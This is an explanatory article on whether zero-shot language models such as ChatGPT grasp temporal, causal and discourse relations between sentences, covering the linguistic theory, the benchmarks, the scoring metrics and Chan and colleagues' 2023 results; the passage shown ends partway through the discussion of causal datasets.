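# Do zero-shot language models understand temporal, causal and discourse relations between sentences?

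## What does it mean to understand how two sentences are related?

Inter-sentential relations are the links in meaning between sentences or clauses. For example, one event may come before another or cause it, and one statement may explain, illustrate or contrast with a neighboring one. Writers leave many of these links unstated and rely on readers to infer them. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, can also infer them when given only instructions.

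Most readers of "Max fell. John pushed him." conclude that the push came first, that it made Max fall, and that the second sentence is there to explain the first, although neither sentence states an order or a cause. Lascarides and Oberlander (1993), in *Temporal Coherence and Defeasible Knowledge*, compare this pair with "Max stood up. John greeted him", which has much the same grammar, but where readers assume the events happened in the order they are told. Grammar alone therefore cannot determine how two sentences are related. In their aspirin example, a small change in wording reverses the cause. If Max took an aspirin and was sick, the sickness led him to take the aspirin, but if he took an overdose of aspirin and was sick, the overdose made him sick. To understand this, the reader has to know what aspirin is for and what too much of it does.

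*Inferring Discourse Relations in Context* (Lascarides, Asher and Oberlander, 1992) expresses this reasoning as rules, some of which hold only by default. One default is that events happened in the order they are told. Another is that if Max fell and John pushed him, the push normally caused the fall. A third rule, that an effect never precedes its cause, has no exceptions. For "Max stood up. John greeted him", only the first default applies. For "Max fell. John pushed him", the two defaults conflict, and the more specific one wins, just as "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". So the push caused the fall, the fall cannot have come first, and the second sentence must be an explanation of the first.

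Context can reverse this order. Suppose John and Max are at the edge of a cliff, John knocks Max down with a blow to the neck, and the story ends with Max rolling off. In that story, the same two sentences describe a fall followed by a push.

These examples are invented, and real readers agree less than the theory suggests. Duff, Sasaki and Altshuler (2025), in *Incremental interpretation of discourse coherence*, asked 30 native English speakers about stories such as "Phil sued Liz. She defaced his shop on Tuesday, with red paint." They showed a 75% preference for reading the event in the second sentence as happening first. When the story went on "because his lawsuit was cruel", the preference reversed. A sizeable minority therefore read the short version the other way, which matters for any test that allows only one correct answer.

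### What a connective adds

A connective is a word or phrase, such as "because", "after", "but" or "for example", that signals how two stretches of text relate. Adding one to the first pair leaves the reader less to infer.

In "Max fell because John pushed him", "because" marks the push as the cause of the fall, so the push came first. Most readers would guess this without the connective, but a connective can also overturn a guess. Kehler (1994), in *Temporal Relations*, gives the pair "Max slipped. He spilt a bucket of water", where the spill follows the slip. Joining the sentences with "because" puts the spill first.

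"Max fell after John pushed him" gives the order of the two events but not the cause. Most people will still assume the push caused the fall, but a writer could add that Max really slipped on some ice without contradicting the sentence. If the sentence used "because" instead of "after", the addition would contradict it.

"Max fell, but John pushed him" is odder. "But" signals that the second clause goes against something the first suggests, perhaps that Max is clumsy. It doesn't mark time or cause, and the sentence sounds like part of an argument over who was at fault.

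Even "and" can affect how readers relate two events. Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and Time*, point out that "The glass broke. John dropped it" makes sense as an event followed by its explanation, while "The glass broke and John dropped it" generally does not allow that reading.

Linguists call a relation explicit when a connective in the text signals it, and implicit when the reader must infer it. The distinction is not always clear, because writers can signal relations in other ways. Zufferey and Degand (2024), in *Defining Connectives and Discourse Relations*, note that a colon can convey a cause and a pair of opposed words can convey a contrast. Connectives can also be ambiguous. "Since" can mean "because" or "from the time that", and Zufferey and Degand report that "but" has as many as 29 different sense tags in one large collection of annotated text.

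### Temporal, causal and discourse relations

A temporal relation places one event or state before, after or overlapping with another in time. A causal relation holds when one event or state brings about another. A discourse relation is how one stretch of text connects to another, for example by giving a reason for it, contrasting with it or giving an example of it. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the first broad evaluation of ChatGPT on these relations, treated them as three families of task with separate datasets.

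They overlap a good deal. A cause normally precedes its effect, so whoever knows the cause usually knows the order. The reverse does not hold: in Wilson and Sperber's "I took out my key and opened the door", the first event precedes the second without causing it. And sometimes cause and effect are simultaneous. "Susan is underage and can't drink" describes two states that hold at the same time, though one follows from the other. This is why the exceptionless rule in Lascarides and colleagues' theory is weaker than "causes come first". With e₁ and e₂ for two events and ≺ for "precedes", it reads:

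cause(e₂, e₁) → ¬(e₁ ≺ e₂)

If e₂ caused e₁, then e₁ did not precede e₂. They may still coincide.

Discourse relations often imply a time order. According to Kehler, a narration moves forward in time, and an explanation moves backward, from an event to its cause. But if someone asks "What bad things happened to Max today?", the slip and the spill are listed in no particular order.

The discourse relation can even run in the opposite direction to the causal one. Duff and colleagues mention the sentence "It is raining because the streets are wet". Rain causes the wet streets, but the speaker is giving the wet streets as evidence of rain. A model that answered "the wet streets" when asked for the cause of the rain would have relied on the word "because" and misunderstood the sentence.

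### The Penn Discourse Treebank

Most research on discourse relations in English uses the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a set of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators have marked relations by hand. Version 2.0, released in 2008, has about 40,600 annotated items, and version 3.0 has 53,631. For a typical relation, the annotators mark the two stretches of text it joins, called Arg1 and Arg2. When the relation is between sentences, Arg1 comes first. The annotators also record the connective and the sense, meaning the kind of relation. If the text has no connective, they insert the one that best expresses the relation, as *Let's be explicit about that* (2021) describes.

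Readers often have to infer how two sentences are related. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, reports 15,544 implicit relations between sentences and 7,330 explicit ones. Within sentences, explicit relations are more common, with 16,905 explicit and 6,188 implicit.

The senses form a hierarchy with four classes at the top. In the examples below, the annotators supplied the connectives in parentheses.

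| Top class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The text relates two situations in time | Executives "squeezed in a few meetings at the hotel before boarding the buses" |
| Contingency | One situation gives the reason, explanation or justification for the other | Budget cuts are necessary "because Congress and the administration have failed to reach agreement" |
| Comparison | The text highlights a difference or similarity, or a gap between what one would expect and what happened | A company "just had a different approach." (however) "Their approach didn't work." |
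| Expansion | One argument carries the exposition forward, for instance with an example | Regional offices were "egregiously overstaffed." (for example) "One office had 19 people doing the work of three" |

Each class is divided into finer types, and some of those have a third level, which in version 3.0 records only direction. "Max fell. John pushed him" would be Contingency, then Cause, then Reason, because Arg2 gives the reason. "Max fell after John pushed him" would be Temporal, then Asynchronous, then Succession, because the event in Arg2 happened first. Few experiments use every label. *Global and Local Hierarchy-aware Contrastive Framework for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2022), for example, tests on the four top classes, plus 11 of the 16 second-level senses in PDTB 2.0 or 14 second-level senses in PDTB 3.0.

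The categories can overlap, and some boundaries between them depend on convention. An annotator may give one "since" two senses, time and reason. Contrast applies when the text highlights at least two differences, while Concession applies when one argument denies something that the other leads the reader to expect. Annotators found the two hard to separate, so for version 3.0 Webber and colleagues adopted a rule to choose Concession whenever both fit. Among explicit relations with one of these two labels, the share of Contrast fell from about 75% to 22%, though few readers would say that the meaning of those sentences had changed. A model that chooses Contrast where the annotators chose Concession may therefore have understood the sentences but not known the rule.

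### Surface cues, and what lies beyond them

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the answer without any grasp of the events. Four kinds matter here.

Connectives are the most obvious clue to how two sentences are related. A program that maps "because" to Contingency and "but" to Comparison will often label explicit relations correctly, whatever the sentences are about.

Order of mention is the next cue. Linguists call the order iconic when a text tells events in the order they happened, and anti-iconic when it reverses them. Lascarides and Oberlander concede that reversals with no signal in the grammar or wording, like the falling pair, are rare. Guessing that the first event mentioned happened first is therefore likely to be correct in most stories.

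"Push" and "fall" often appear together in text, as do "drop" and "break". A program could also use these word associations to pick a likely cause without identifying who pushed whom.

Uneven label frequencies, which are a property of the test rather than the sentences, can also inflate a score. MATRES, a collection of news articles used to test event ordering, has 13,577 event pairs, of which 6,874 are labeled "before" according to *CoCoLM* (2020). A program that always answered "before" would be right about half the time.

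People use such cues too. In a French reading experiment, *From implicit to explicit*, readers read explicit relations faster than implicit ones. Using "because" as evidence is part of reading well, but a reader who has only the cue can get the relation wrong when the cue doesn't match the events.

So a model that goes beyond surface cues should give the same answer when the wording changes but the events do not. It should say that the push came first for both "John pushed Max. Max fell" and "Max fell. John pushed him", with or without "because". It should also change its answer when the events change but the wording barely does, as in the cliff's edge example. Duff and colleagues ran a similar test on people. They swapped the roles in the lawsuit story, so that Phil sued Liz and the next sentence was "He defaced her shop". Almost every word stayed the same, but Phil's vandalism is a poor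 reason for him to sue, and the preference for reading the event mentioned second as having happened first weakened.

Two further signs of understanding are consistency and noticing when a connective does not fit. Someone who says that the push came before the fall should also say that the fall came after the push, and someone who calls the push the cause should not place it later. A connective does not fit if, for example, a story says that Manny wants publicity for a garage sale and continues, "However, he arranged for flyers to be made." *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives* reviews experiments which found that such mismatches heavily disrupt reading. A single right answer of any of these kinds could be luck, so understanding has to be judged from the pattern across many pairs. Whether even a perfect pattern would amount to understanding, in a system that learned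 from text alone, is still disputed.

### Language models and how researchers question them

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word (strictly, each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The trained model will attempt almost any task a user can describe, including deciding which of two events happened first.

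In zero-shot prompting, the researcher gives the model instructions and the item, with no worked examples and no training on that task. Chan and colleagues tested the April 2023 version of ChatGPT this way, using both a plain multiple-choice question and a more elaborate prompt that explained the task or pointed the model to what mattered. In-context learning, also called few-shot prompting, adds a few worked examples to the prompt. These examples affect only that answer and don't change the model's weights. Chan and colleagues used as many examples as there were labels.

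In supervised training, researchers adjust a model's weights on thousands of labelled items until its answers match the annotators' labels, then test it on items it has not seen. On the PDTB, they commonly train on sections 2 to 20 and test on sections 21 and 22. A supervised model can therefore pick up patterns specific to its benchmark, such as how common each label is and where the annotators draw the line between Contrast and Concession. A zero-shot model is at a disadvantage here because it can learn about these patterns only from the label names and whatever the prompt explains. It still has what it learned from ordinary text, including that "because" tends to introduce a cause and that stories mostly tell events in the order they happened.

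## How do benchmarks test these relations and score the answers?

A benchmark is a set of texts with questions that people have already answered, plus a rule for turning a model's replies into a score.

### One item, from news article to score

TimeBank-Dense is a set of news articles in which annotators labeled the order of events. One article reports that the Organization of African Unity would investigate the genocide in Rwanda, and that a panel would look into who shot down President Juvenal Habyarimana's plane in 1994. The gold label (the answer counted as correct) for "investigate" and "shot" is AFTER, because the investigation comes after the shooting, although the text mentions the investigation first.

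Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT this passage, named the two event words and asked how they were related in time. The options were AFTER, BEFORE, SIMULTANEOUS, NONE, INCLUDES and IS_INCLUDED. ChatGPT incorrectly chose NONE. When the researchers asked instead for the temporal order "from" the first word "to" the second, and told it to answer in one word, it correctly answered AFTER. Direction matters in such a question because swapping the two words turns AFTER into BEFORE.

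A chat model writes text, so a scorer has to convert each reply into a label. Chan and colleagues made this easier by asking for a letter, a number or a single word, but the replies still varied. When asked for "1" or "2", ChatGPT often wrote "2." with a full stop. For another item, the researchers accepted a reply that repeated a whole answer option, including the sample connective listed beside the label in the prompt.

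Some replies match none of the labels. On implicit discourse relations, for example, ChatGPT sometimes answered that there was no clear relation between the two arguments. A scorer can count such replies as errors or leave those items out. A model that gets 50 of 100 items right and gives no usable answer to 10 scores 50% under the first rule and 56% under the second.

Chance also affects the scores. Chan and colleagues ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to its choice of words, so the same question could get a different answer the next time. In *BeDiscovER*, a later collection of discourse tests, Li and Carenini (2025) ran each experiment three times and reported averages. They also gave their models the full news article with the two events tagged, whereas the sample prompts from Chan and colleagues contain only a short passage.

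### Datasets for the order of events

All three temporal datasets draw from the same collection of news articles, but their creators chose different pairs of events to compare.

An earlier collection, TimeBank, labeled only the relations that annotators thought important, so a missing label could mean either that they had found no relation or that they had never looked. To fix this, Cassidy, McDowell and colleagues (2014) built TimeBank-Dense from 36 TimeBank articles, as described in *An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering*. Their tool did not let annotators skip any pair of events or times within a sentence or between neighboring sentences. It also filled in whatever followed from earlier answers. For example, if one event fell within a certain day and that day came before another event, the tool labeled the first event as earlier, and the annotator could not override it. The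 labels for an article therefore never contradict each other.

The result was 12,715 relations with six labels: before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous and vague. Vague is the most common, at 46%. Annotators were told to choose a definite label if they were 80% confident that the writer meant it, and pairs without a majority label were marked vague. Chan and colleagues call this label NONE in their prompt, so a model given only the prompt could easily take it to mean that the events are unrelated.

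Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, thought many of these event pairs should not have been compared. For example, one article says that Serbian police tried to restore order and that at least 51 people were killed in clashes. The police may never have restored order, so there is no good answer to whether they did so before the killings. In their own dataset, MATRES, they put intentions, opinions and hypothetical events on separate timelines and compared events only with others on the same timeline.

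Ning and colleagues also dropped the ends of events, which annotators found much harder to place than the beginnings, so MATRES records only which event started first. Crowd workers answered two questions about each pair: could the first event have started before the second, and could the second have started before the first? Two yeses mean VAGUE, two noes mean EQUAL, a yes then a no means BEFORE, and a no then a yes means AFTER. MATRES began with the 36 TimeBank-Dense articles, and the later version described in *Joint Constrained Learning for Event-Event Relation Extraction* (2020) covers 275.

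These decisions changed many of the answers. Of the 1,783 pairs that the two datasets share, 800 are labeled vague in TimeBank-Dense, and 450 of those are labeled BEFORE in MATRES. In one sentence, someone "said a prayer" when it "became" clear that controllers could not contact a plane. The correct answer for "became" and "said" is vague in TimeBank-Dense and BEFORE in MATRES.

*TDDiscourse* (Naik, Breitfeller and Rose, 2019) covers event pairs that are more than one sentence apart in the same 36 articles. Zero-shot studies usually use its hand-labeled subset, TDD-Man (or TDDMan), which has 6,150 pairs. The dataset also has a larger subset derived automatically from dates. In one article, a bomb blast shocks the Atlanta Olympics in 1996, and in January 1997 a bomb at an abortion clinic hurts more people. To see that "blast" comes before "hurt", a reader has to notice that the second bomb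 caused the injuries. Naik and colleagues analyzed 107 of the manual test pairs and found that about a quarter could be settled from the sentences containing the two events, while about 59% required reasoning through other events in the article.

TDD-Man has no vague label, so annotators had to give every pair a definite answer. They looked for evidence in the text first and then used world knowledge, for example that people cook dinner before eating it. If neither determined the answer, they assumed that the article told events in the order they happened. Some gold labels therefore depend on order of mention, which is a surface cue.

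### Datasets for cause and effect

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. Each gives a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect. In an example from Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), *SemEval 2012 Task 7*, a man has fallen unconscious, and the alternatives are that an assailant struck him on the head or took his wallet. Both could have happened, but only the blow is a good explanation. Gordon notes on the project's web page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, that the correct alternative is placed at random, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

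Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) used the same format in *e-CARE*, a larger set of 21,324 questions. They gave crowd workers general statements, such as that copper is a good thermal conductor, and asked them to write a cause and an effect that each statement would explain. In the copper question, Tom holds a copper block and heats it on a fire, and the model must decide whether his fingers feel burnt immediately or the block stays the same.

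The worker who wrote the right alternative also wrote the wrong one and tried to keep the two similar. Du and colleagues then replaced wrong alternatives that a program could spot from the wording. To check the result, they showed three language models the two alternatives without the premise. The models picked the right one 54% to 56% of the time on the test set, so the alternatives alone gave little clue to the answer. People got 92% right on a sample of 200 full questions. Because the test set answers weren't public, Chan and colleagues used the 2,132 validation questions.

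*HeadlineCause* (Gusev and Tikhonov, 2021) covers causal relations between real news headlines in English and Russian. Ten crowd workers judged each pair of headlines. One headline counts as causing another if the second event could not have happened without the first. For example, "Oklahoma spent $2 million on malaria drug touted by Trump" causes "Gov. Kevin Stitt defends $2 million purchase of malaria drug touted by Trump", because Stitt could not have defended the purchase if it had not been made.

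The workers had seven options, including that one headline refutes the other or that both report the same event. The simpler version of the dataset merges these into three: A causes B, B causes A, or neither. Gusev and Tikhonov kept only pairs on which at least seven workers agreed, and discarded those in which the supposed effect appeared before its cause. This left 5,416 of the 10,078 English pairs. The filtering makes the answers more reliable but also removes many of the pairs that people find hard.

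Some headlines looked so much like causes that the researchers' trained models labeled them as causes regardless of the other headline in the pair. The researchers found the headlines most prone to this and added pairs in which those headlines were not causes.

### Datasets for discourse relations

Chan and colleagues used the standard test sections of the Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0. Their prompt gives both arguments, plus the connective if the relation is explicit. In one implicit item, a speaker has been "spending a lot of time in Los Angeles talking to TV production people", then says that in such a competitive market "everyone is looking for a way to get viewers more excited". The gold label is Contingency at the top level and Cause at the second level, since the competition explains the visits. ChatGPT chose Cause from a list of eleven second-level senses, but chose Expansion, which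 doesn't contain Cause, when given only the four top-level classes.

The label names are abstract, so the more elaborate prompts pair each one with a typical connective, such as "so" for Cause and "specifically" for Restatement.

DiscoGeM has 6,505 items that test implicit relations in European Parliament speeches, novels and Wikipedia. Crowd workers chose connectives that would fit between two arguments instead of picking from a list of technical labels, and a fixed table converted each connective into a sense like those of the Penn Discourse Treebank. Chan and colleagues' prompt lists 18 labels, such as "arg1-as-denier" and "arg2-as-subst". Their improved prompt pairs "arg1-as-denier" with the phrase "despite the fact that", which is closer to what the workers saw.

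Two more datasets consist of chat between several people. STAC comes from players negotiating trades in an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, and Molweni from users seeking technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. People in a group chat often reply to something said several messages earlier, so a model has to identify which messages are connected and how. In one STAC game, a player writes "sorry raef-" and then "at least i forgot to play it". The gold answer links the two messages and labels the link Explanation.

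The table gives the test sets that Chan and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Text | Test items | Answers to choose from | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | News | 1,427 event pairs | 6 | Order two events in the same or neighboring sentences |
| MATRES | News | 837 event pairs | 4 | Say which event started first |
| TDD-Man | News | 1,500 event pairs | 5 | Order two events more than one sentence apart |
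| COPA | Short written questions | 500 questions | 2 | Pick the likelier cause or effect |
| e-CARE | Short written questions | 2,132 questions | 2 | Pick the likelier cause or effect |
| HeadlineCause | English headlines | 542 pairs | 3 | Say whether one headline caused the other, and which |
| Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 | *Wall Street Journal* | 1,039 implicit relations, plus a set of explicit ones | 4 classes or 11 senses | Name the relation between two arguments |
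| DiscoGeM | Speeches, novels, Wikipedia | 1,286 implicit relations | 18 | Name the relation between two arguments |
| STAC | Game chat | 111 dialogues with 1,128 relations | 16 per link | Find the linked messages and name each relation |
| Molweni | Technical support chat | 500 dialogues with 3,911 relations | 16 per link | Find the linked messages and name each relation |

### Choosing a cause, naming a relation, building a graph

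"Max fell. John pushed him" could serve as an item in any of these formats, and each would ask for something different.

A COPA-style question would be "What caused Max to fall?", with the options "John pushed him" and "John greeted him." The question already includes the causal relation, so the model only has to choose the event that fits. It needs to know that pushes cause falls, but it doesn't have to infer that the two sentences are causally related.

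In benchmarks styled after the Penn Discourse Treebank, the model sees two sentences and has to label the relation between them. For the sentences about Max, it has to choose Cause over Restatement, Conjunction, Synchrony and the other labels. Someone who understood that the push made Max fall could still hesitate, because the sentences also describe events in a time order. A wrong answer may only mean that the model did not know the annotators' rules, as with Contrast and Concession. The temporal datasets use the same format with fewer labels.

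In the dialogue datasets, the sentences are messages in a longer conversation, and the model has to return a graph, which is a list of links between messages with a relation for each link. A STAC dialogue has about ten messages on average, which make 45 possible pairs. With 16 relations, there are 720 possible labeled links, of which about ten are correct. A model that misses a link also can't get credit for its relation. To test labeling separately, Chan and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the correct links and asked only for the relations.

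Researchers can convert a dataset from one format to another. *Formulation Comparison for Timeline Construction using LLMs* (2024) mentions a project that rewrote four event-ordering datasets as inference problems, and a dataset called TORQUE that tests event order through reading comprehension questions. Li and Carenini pose all their tasks as open-ended questions, but in many of them the model has to choose from a given list.

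### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, is the usual measure for the causal datasets. It is easy to understand, but when some labels are much more common than others, it can hide poor performance on the rare ones.

Suppose a test has 100 event pairs, of which 60 are BEFORE, 25 AFTER, 10 INCLUDES and 5 SIMULTANEOUS. Program A ignores the text and always answers BEFORE. It gets 60 right, so its accuracy is 0.60. Program B uses the text and gets 60% of the pairs right for each label, so its accuracy is also 0.60.

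F1 can tell the two programs apart. It combines two numbers that researchers calculate for each label. Precision is the share of the program's BEFORE answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true BEFORE pairs that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Program A answered BEFORE 100 times and was right 60 times, so its precision is 0.60. It found all 60 true cases, so its recall is 1. Its F1 for BEFORE is 2 × 0.60 × 1 / 1.60 = 0.75. It found no true cases of the other three labels, so its F1 for each of them is 0.

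Macro-F1 is the plain average of these four scores. For Program A that is 0.75 / 4, or about 0.19. The table compares Program A with Program B, assuming that B gives each label the number of times shown.

| Label | True cases | A: answers given | A: correct | A: F1 | B: answers given | B: correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | 60 | 100 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 36 | 0.69 |
| AFTER | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0.55 |
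| INCLUDES | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 0.44 |
| SIMULTANEOUS | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | | | | 0.60 | | | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | | | | 0.19 | | | 0.53 |

Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before calculating precision and recall. When a program gives exactly one answer per item and the score includes every label, each wrong answer is both a false alarm for one label and a miss for another, so precision and recall are equal and micro-F1 is the same as accuracy. Both programs score 0.60.

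Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The implicit test set of the Penn Discourse Treebank has 269 Cause items but only 7 Pragmatic Cause items, in which one argument justifies a claim. Pragmatic Cause still counts for an eleventh of the macro-F1 score, so one or two lucky answers can change the score noticeably.

The dialogue datasets also use micro-F1, but there it differs from accuracy because a model can predict more or fewer links than the conversation contains. Suppose a conversation has 10 true links and a model predicts 12. Of those 12, 5 are correct links, and 2 of those 5 also have the right relation. For links alone, precision is 5/12 and recall is 5/10, so F1 is 0.45. When the relation must also be right, F1 falls to 0.18.

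### Baselines, and why the scores are not comparable

A score should be compared with what a program could get without understanding anything. A random baseline is the expected score from picking each label with equal probability. With four labels, it is 25% accuracy however common each label is. A program that guessed at random but gave each label as often as it occurs would be right about 43% of the time in the worked example. A majority baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer, as Program A does.

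Published random baselines are worth checking. Chan and colleagues list 20% for HeadlineCause, but their prompt offers three answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The majority baseline, which always answers "no", would be 78% accurate because 421 of the 542 English test pairs have no causal link.

A score of 50% means different things on different benchmarks. On COPA it is what random guessing would get. On HeadlineCause it is well below the score for always answering "no". On the implicit relations of the Penn Discourse Treebank, with eleven senses, always answering Cause gives an accuracy of 26% and a macro-F1 of about 4%, so 50% would be a good result. On TDD-Man it would beat the 37% majority baseline that Naik and colleagues calculated, which none of the four trained systems in their paper reached. On labeled links in STAC, it would be close to the 55.7% of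 the best trained system that Chan and colleagues list.

Scores on the same dataset may not be comparable either. *Temporal Relation Extraction with a Graph-Based Deep Biaffine Attention Model* (2022) reports that the standard micro-average for TimeBank-Dense leaves out the NONE label. A program that always answered NONE would therefore score zero, though it would score close to 50% if every label counted. The reported size of the test set also varies. Chan and colleagues count 1,427 event pairs for TimeBank-Dense, as do Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) in *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, while Li and Carenini list 1,515 examples.

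The choice of gold labels can affect a score as much as the program does. Ning and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on the same event pairs with two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.69 with the MATRES labels and 0.48 with the TimeBank-Dense labels.

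## What did ChatGPT score when all three kinds of relation were tested?

In April 2023, Chan and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the model behind ChatGPT, on thirteen complete test sets, counting the explicit and implicit relations of the Penn Discourse Treebank separately. These were the sets described above and two more that apply discourse relations to commonsense reasoning. The results were published in March 2024. ChatGPT did well at picking a likely cause or effect, but badly at ordering events, at naming relations that no connective marked, and at working out who was replying to whom in a group chat. Much stronger models have since replaced this one, so its scores are a historical baseline.

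### The three prompts

Chan and colleagues wrote a plain prompt for each task, which was usually a bare multiple-choice question.

They then rewrote each prompt by hand. For event order, they spelled out the direction, as in the Rwanda question. For causes, they replaced the clumsy "The cause of The cashier opened the cash register is:" with a question about which choice was more likely to have caused that event. For discourse relations, they added a typical connective to each label. The first two changes make the question clearer, but the third also gives the model information about what the labels mean.

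The last version added solved examples to the rewritten prompt, usually one per label. The researchers picked them from the training data because they were easy to tell apart. The COPA prompt had two, one about a shirt that shrank in the dryer and one about a moon that became visible after dark.

ChatGPT's answers varied a little from run to run, but each setting has only one published score, so small differences between scores mean little. On the 837 event pairs of MATRES, the choice of test items alone gives a score near 48% a margin of error of about three points.

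### Order of events

The table gives micro-F1 scores, with random guessing and the best trained system that Chan and colleagues listed for comparison.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompt | With examples | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | 15.0 | 23.3 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 68.7 |
| MATRES | 25.8 | 35.0 | 47.9 | 44.9 | 84.0 |
| TDD-Man | 17.3 | 14.1 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |

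Chan and colleagues write that ChatGPT trails trained models by more than 30% on all three datasets. With the best prompt, the gaps are 41.7 points on TimeBank-Dense, 36.1 on MATRES and 28.7 on TDD-Man. The TDD-Man gap is smaller mainly because the trained system also scores poorly there.

A program that always picks the most common label is a stronger baseline than random guessing, and it beats ChatGPT's best score of 47.9. *Effective Distant Supervision for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2020) reports that this program gets an F1 of 54.3 on the MATRES test set. That F1 does not count vague pairs as ones the program should have found. When every pair counts, the program is right 50.7% of the time.

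On TDD-Man, where the two events are more than one sentence apart, ChatGPT scored below random guessing with all three prompts. Its best score was only half a point below guessing, or about eight of 1,500 pairs, so the safer conclusion is that it did no better than guessing.

The solved examples didn't help on any of the three datasets. Chan and colleagues found that the examples improved the scores for INCLUDES and IS_INCLUDED, which are harder to tell apart, but lowered them for BEFORE and AFTER, which are much more common. Some of the examples could easily have confused a reader too. In one, an assassination "reignited the civil war", and the order of "assassination" and "reignited" is labeled SIMULTANEOUS, though most people would put the assassination first. The examples in the TDD-Man prompt also listed NONE as a possible answer, which the real question did not.

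Chan and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to answer BEFORE. They took this as a sign of limited understanding, because the first event in the question usually comes first in the text too, so the model may have been following the order of mention. That is plausible, but they did not compare event pairs that the text mentions in chronological order with pairs it mentions in reverse.

There is also reason to doubt that this habit caused the low scores, because BEFORE is often the correct answer. It makes up 58% of MATRES once the vague pairs are left out, according to *Will LLMs Replace the Encoder-Only Models in Temporal Relation Classification?* (2024). ChatGPT would have scored higher on that dataset by always answering BEFORE.

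The habit also depended on how the question was asked. Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou tested ChatGPT on the same three datasets that month, and their *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT* gives precision and recall for each label. Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model gave a label compared with how often that label was the right answer. When they asked for the relation in a single question on TDD-Man, ChatGPT answered SIMULTANEOUS ten times too often and BEFORE about a quarter less often than it should have. When they asked a series of yes-or-no questions, it answered BEFORE twice as often as it should have.

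### Was too little human feedback to blame?

Chan and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT was weak on event order because it had received too little human feedback on this skill during training. If people rated few answers about the order of events, the model would have had little chance to improve.

They did not test this idea. A test would require information about the feedback ChatGPT received, or two versions of a model that differed only in that feedback.

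The closest evidence comes from *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared base versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models with chat versions that Meta had trained further for conversation. In one test, the models had to say whether one event came before another, then answer the same question with "after", and an item counted as correct only if both answers were right. Without examples in the prompt, the largest base model got 6.6% of items right and its chat version got 38.5%. The chat versions were also better at putting lists of events in order. On questions about typical durations and times, the gains were less consistent, and when the prompt included examples, the largest chat model did slightly worse than its base version.

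Further training of this kind can therefore help with temporal tasks. But Meta's chat training used both human ratings and example conversations, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped, or whether feedback specifically on event order would have. Qiu and colleagues also found that only two of the 756 training tasks in a large public instruction-following collection were temporal. That fits the suggestion, but OpenAI used a different collection.

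The news articles checked mentioned only 56% of event pairs in the order in which they happened, so a model trained on such articles would get only weak clues about time from the order of sentences. This could cause problems even before the model is trained on human feedback.

Rewriting the question raised ChatGPT's MATRES score by 12.9 points without any new training, so at least some of its weakness came from how the researchers had first phrased it.

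### Causes and effects

The measure on the causal datasets is accuracy. The trained system is RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers trained on labeled examples from each benchmark.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompt | With examples | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| e-CARE | 74.8 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| HeadlineCause | 71.4 | 72.7 | 36.2 | 73.5 |

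ChatGPT beat the trained model on COPA with every prompt, and with two examples in the prompt it got 485 of the 500 questions right. It also beat the trained model on e-CARE, although people score about 92% there. Rewording the question helped on e-CARE. In one item, people walk along a stream, and the choices are that they found lots of fish in it or that they went to ponds. ChatGPT chose the ponds when Chan and colleagues asked for "the effect of They walked along the stream", but chose the fish when they asked which choice was more likely to be the effect.

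From these results, Chan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT is strong at "detecting and reasoning about causal relationships". There is little evidence that it detects them well. Only HeadlineCause tests whether a model can tell if there is a causal relation, since COPA and e-CARE questions already state the relation. ChatGPT's best accuracy on HeadlineCause was 72.7%, below the 78% it would have gotten by always answering "no". RoBERTa also scored below 78%.

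Adding examples to the HeadlineCause prompt halved ChatGPT's accuracy, to 36.2%. The prompt contained three solved pairs of headlines: one unrelated, one in which A causes B, and one in which B causes A. Two of the three were causal, compared with about one in five pairs in the test. Chan and colleagues found that ChatGPT got better at identifying causes and effects but worse at recognizing that two headlines were unrelated. It got about 196 pairs right, so it must have misjudged at least 225 of the 421 pairs that have no causal link. In the paper's example, the first headline is about a governor encouraging creative developers during a lockdown, and the second is about the government hinting that it would extend the lockdown. With the first two prompts, ChatGPT correctly answered that there was no causal link, but when the prompt included the solved pairs, it said that the first headline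 caused the second.

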